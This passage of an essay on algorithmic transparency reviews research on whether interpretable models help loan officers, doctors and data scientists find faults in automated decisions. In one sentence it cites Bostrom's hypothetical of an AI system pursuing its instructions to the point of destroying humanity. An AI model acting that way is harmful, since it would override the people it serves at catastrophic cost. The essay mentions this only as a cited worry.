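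Transparency is harder to replace when someone wants to contest a decision. A refused applicant only needs to see the data the lender used to correct a mistake in her file. But if the data are right and she thinks the lender gave one item far too much weight, she needs to know the weight. A right of appeal to a loan officer wouldn't avoid this, because the officer would need some idea of what the model counted against her before deciding whether to overrule it.

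### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Loan officers are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven, dishevelled one. The credit checker would probably give a different reason for the decision, and might sincerely believe it. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons later.

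Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to rules that require more than people offer one another. Someone who has spent months choosing a career or a house will usually explain the choice in a few sentences, by naming the most decisive of three or four factors and saying why it mattered. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's decision should be explained in the same way, and that details of its internal structure are usually unhelpful. The American rule that lenders must state their principal reasons requires roughly this kind of explanation.

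The psychology writer Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that opaque AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that this does not make it a mistake to demand more transparency. Human decision-making evolved slowly and works much the same way in everyone, so we know roughly how it goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for very different goals. An opaque model, unlike a prejudiced official, might therefore discriminate in a way that nobody has thought to look for. Hill also mentions a more extreme worry from writers such as Nick Bostrom, that an AI system might pursue its instructions to the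 point of destroying humanity, which no human official would choose to do.

Hill is right that unfamiliar failures call for closer inspection, though he probably exaggerates how alike people are. Two loan officers can disagree about the same file. The network is easier to investigate than either officer in one respect, because an auditor can submit the same application 1,000 times with one entry changed and compare the answers. But a fault in the network can affect everyone who applies, not just the people one prejudiced officer sees.

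The comparison with people also does little to justify a black box when a readable model would work as well. We put up with invented reasons from loan officers because we can't inspect how they decide, but a lender can show the formula of a readable model.

### Which harms would a readable model expose?

Many harms that people blame on black boxes have other causes, and an interpretable model would expose only some of them.

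| Cause | Example | Would an interpretable model expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error in one person's data | A typing mistake in a COMPAS questionnaire | Only if the person can see her data; the formula would then show whether the error mattered |
| Misleading pattern in the training data | An X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" | Often, if the reader knows the subject |
| Wrong target | A health programme that predicted costs instead of illness | Rarely |
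| Unfair rule | Exam grades in England that depended on a school's past results | Yes, but someone still has to change the rule |
| Misuse | Judges who don't realise that COMPAS ignores the current charge | Partly; the list of factors would show what was missing |
| Secrecy | BreezoMeter's air-quality ratings | Only if the company published the model |
| Complexity | A refusal that the lender's own engineers can't trace | Yes |

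The health programme is the clearest case of a harm that readability would not have prevented. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of doctors, summarises an investigation by Obermeyer and colleagues into a widely used algorithm that assigned patients a risk level based on their expected health-care costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients at the same risk level, so the algorithm was less likely to identify them as needing extra care.

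A readable formula might not help. Suppose two patients each have three chronic illnesses, and proper treatment costs $4,000 a year for each illness. One patient gets all the treatment she needs and costs $12,000. The other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A formula that adds up the cost of last year's visits could predict both figures perfectly, and every term would look sensible. It would still put the second patient lower on the list. To find the problem, someone has to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict, then compare the scores with a direct measure of illness.

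*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for doctors, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, including what the model predicted, whether the developers studied similar patients, and who is accountable when it fails. None of the questions is about how the model works inside.

The exam grades in England show that people can understand a rule and still be harmed by it. According to Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, a simple algorithm gave weight to each school's historical results, which favoured rich schools, and students protested around the country. Brookings uses the case to argue that understanding a biased model does little to create trust. But the case also gives some support to transparency, since the students knew what to object to. They might have found it much harder to object to a neural network that had learned the same preference without anyone writing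 it down.

Disclosure is the remedy for secrecy, but courts have not always required it. Brookings cites *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in which the court held that a risk-assessment algorithm's lack of explainability and possible racial bias did not violate due process. Companies may also have little reason to disclose voluntarily. Rudin, quoted in IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, says the companies that profit from such models are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions.

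Complexity directly causes only one of the harms in the table, the refusal that nobody can trace. Its larger effect is to hide misleading patterns learned from the data. The premise is therefore too strong, but opacity does make some harms harder to find and challenge. That is a good reason to prefer an interpretable model, if its users notice the problems it exposes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard similarly argue that a less accurate but interpretable model may sometimes be better for patients, because the benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with its output.

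### Experiments with an interpretable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four careful experiments on this question, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model, a linear formula with either two or eight features. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only which features the model used and the price it predicted. The predictions were identical for the apartments the researchers compared, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

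The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups, one of which had no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing its predictions. They also rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature formula rated theirs. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though most people would have made better estimates by doing so.

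The researchers also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction, using an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for all three, and priced the apartment at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked out why, yet they corrected the price less than those who didn't see it (p = 0.003). Those shown the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. For a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that the model also overpriced, the researchers found no significant difference.

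They had expected the opposite result, and ran three more experiments to find out what was going on.

| Experiment | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the odd apartment's price less? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | People estimated the price themselves before seeing the model's prediction | No significant difference |
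| 4 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction first; some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that in the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, so those who could calculate it already had a high number in mind. But the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody made that guess, so this can't fully explain it. The other is that the formula gave people too much to look at, and they overlooked the odd apartment. This fits with the fact that the warning worked. A lender could add the same sort of warning to a neural network, since software can flag an unusual application without explaining the model.

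These results don't show that complicated models are safer. The "black box" was the same sort of linear formula with its numbers hidden, so the experiments tested the effect of secrecy, not complexity. The participants were American online workers who received a flat $2.50 for the first experiment and had little time to study the model. Rudin's best examples involve specialists who studied a model at length and then repaired it. Still, a loan officer who has to process 50 applications in a day may behave more like the online workers than like Rudin's specialists.

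### Data scientists looking for faults

Specialists don't always find the faults either. In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset with several planted problems. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six participants used an interpretable model, a GAM, and five used SHAP to explain boosted trees.

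For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One of the GAM users saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and one that the data listed the same type of employer under several names. On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six issues, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

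Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, showing 100 of them the GAM and the other 97 SHAP. About half of each group got charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who used the GAM, the interpretable model, read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, were more confident that they understood them, and found the task less demanding. When the charts were rearranged into nonsense, GAM users were also more likely to doubt that the model was reasonable. But about two-thirds of all participants thought the model was ready to deploy, and neither the tool nor the rearranged charts made a significant difference to that decision. Many relied on their general experience or took the existence of a chart as reassurance.

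The comparison favours interpretable models, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the two groups saw different charts as well as different models. Survey participants also couldn't explore the data for themselves. Two of the researchers, Harsha Nori and Rich Caruana, helped develop the GAM software.

In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) attributed this kind of behaviour to people settling for an understanding that seems good enough. They added interactive features to encourage more careful thought, but the features didn't help.

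Experience may matter more than chart design. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. Novices mostly used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and wanted to work efficiently. This fits the 2020 study's finding that more experienced participants were less inclined to deploy a model after seeing nonsensical explanations. The 2026 study had 23 participants and no randomly assigned comparison, so it can't show whether these habits lead to better decisions.

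### Experiments with post-hoc explanations

Most people affected by a black-box model may never see a post-hoc explanation of it. Brookings cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most of the organisations used them internally to help engineers check their models. Participants said explanations were hard to offer to the public because of privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good ones in real time.

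Shorter feature attributions may be no more useful to people than longer ones. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could tell which of two black boxes was more accurate. The number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect (0.02 on the log-odds scale, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Earlier research had found, much as the apartment experiments did, that people could predict a model's output more easily when the model had fewer features. Predicting a model's output is apparently a different skill from judging whether the output is right.

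A biased model can mislead doctors too. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with an AI system they had deliberately biased against certain patients, such as elderly or obese people, and with image explanations of its predictions. *An Exploratory Study* reports that the biased system significantly reduced clinicians' accuracy. That drop measures the damage from the predictions, so it can't show by itself whether the explanations helped or hurt. But it is a problem for Durán and Jongsma, who rely on doctors to assess a model's recommendations before acting on them, because doctors can overrule a biased prediction only if they notice that something is wrong with it.
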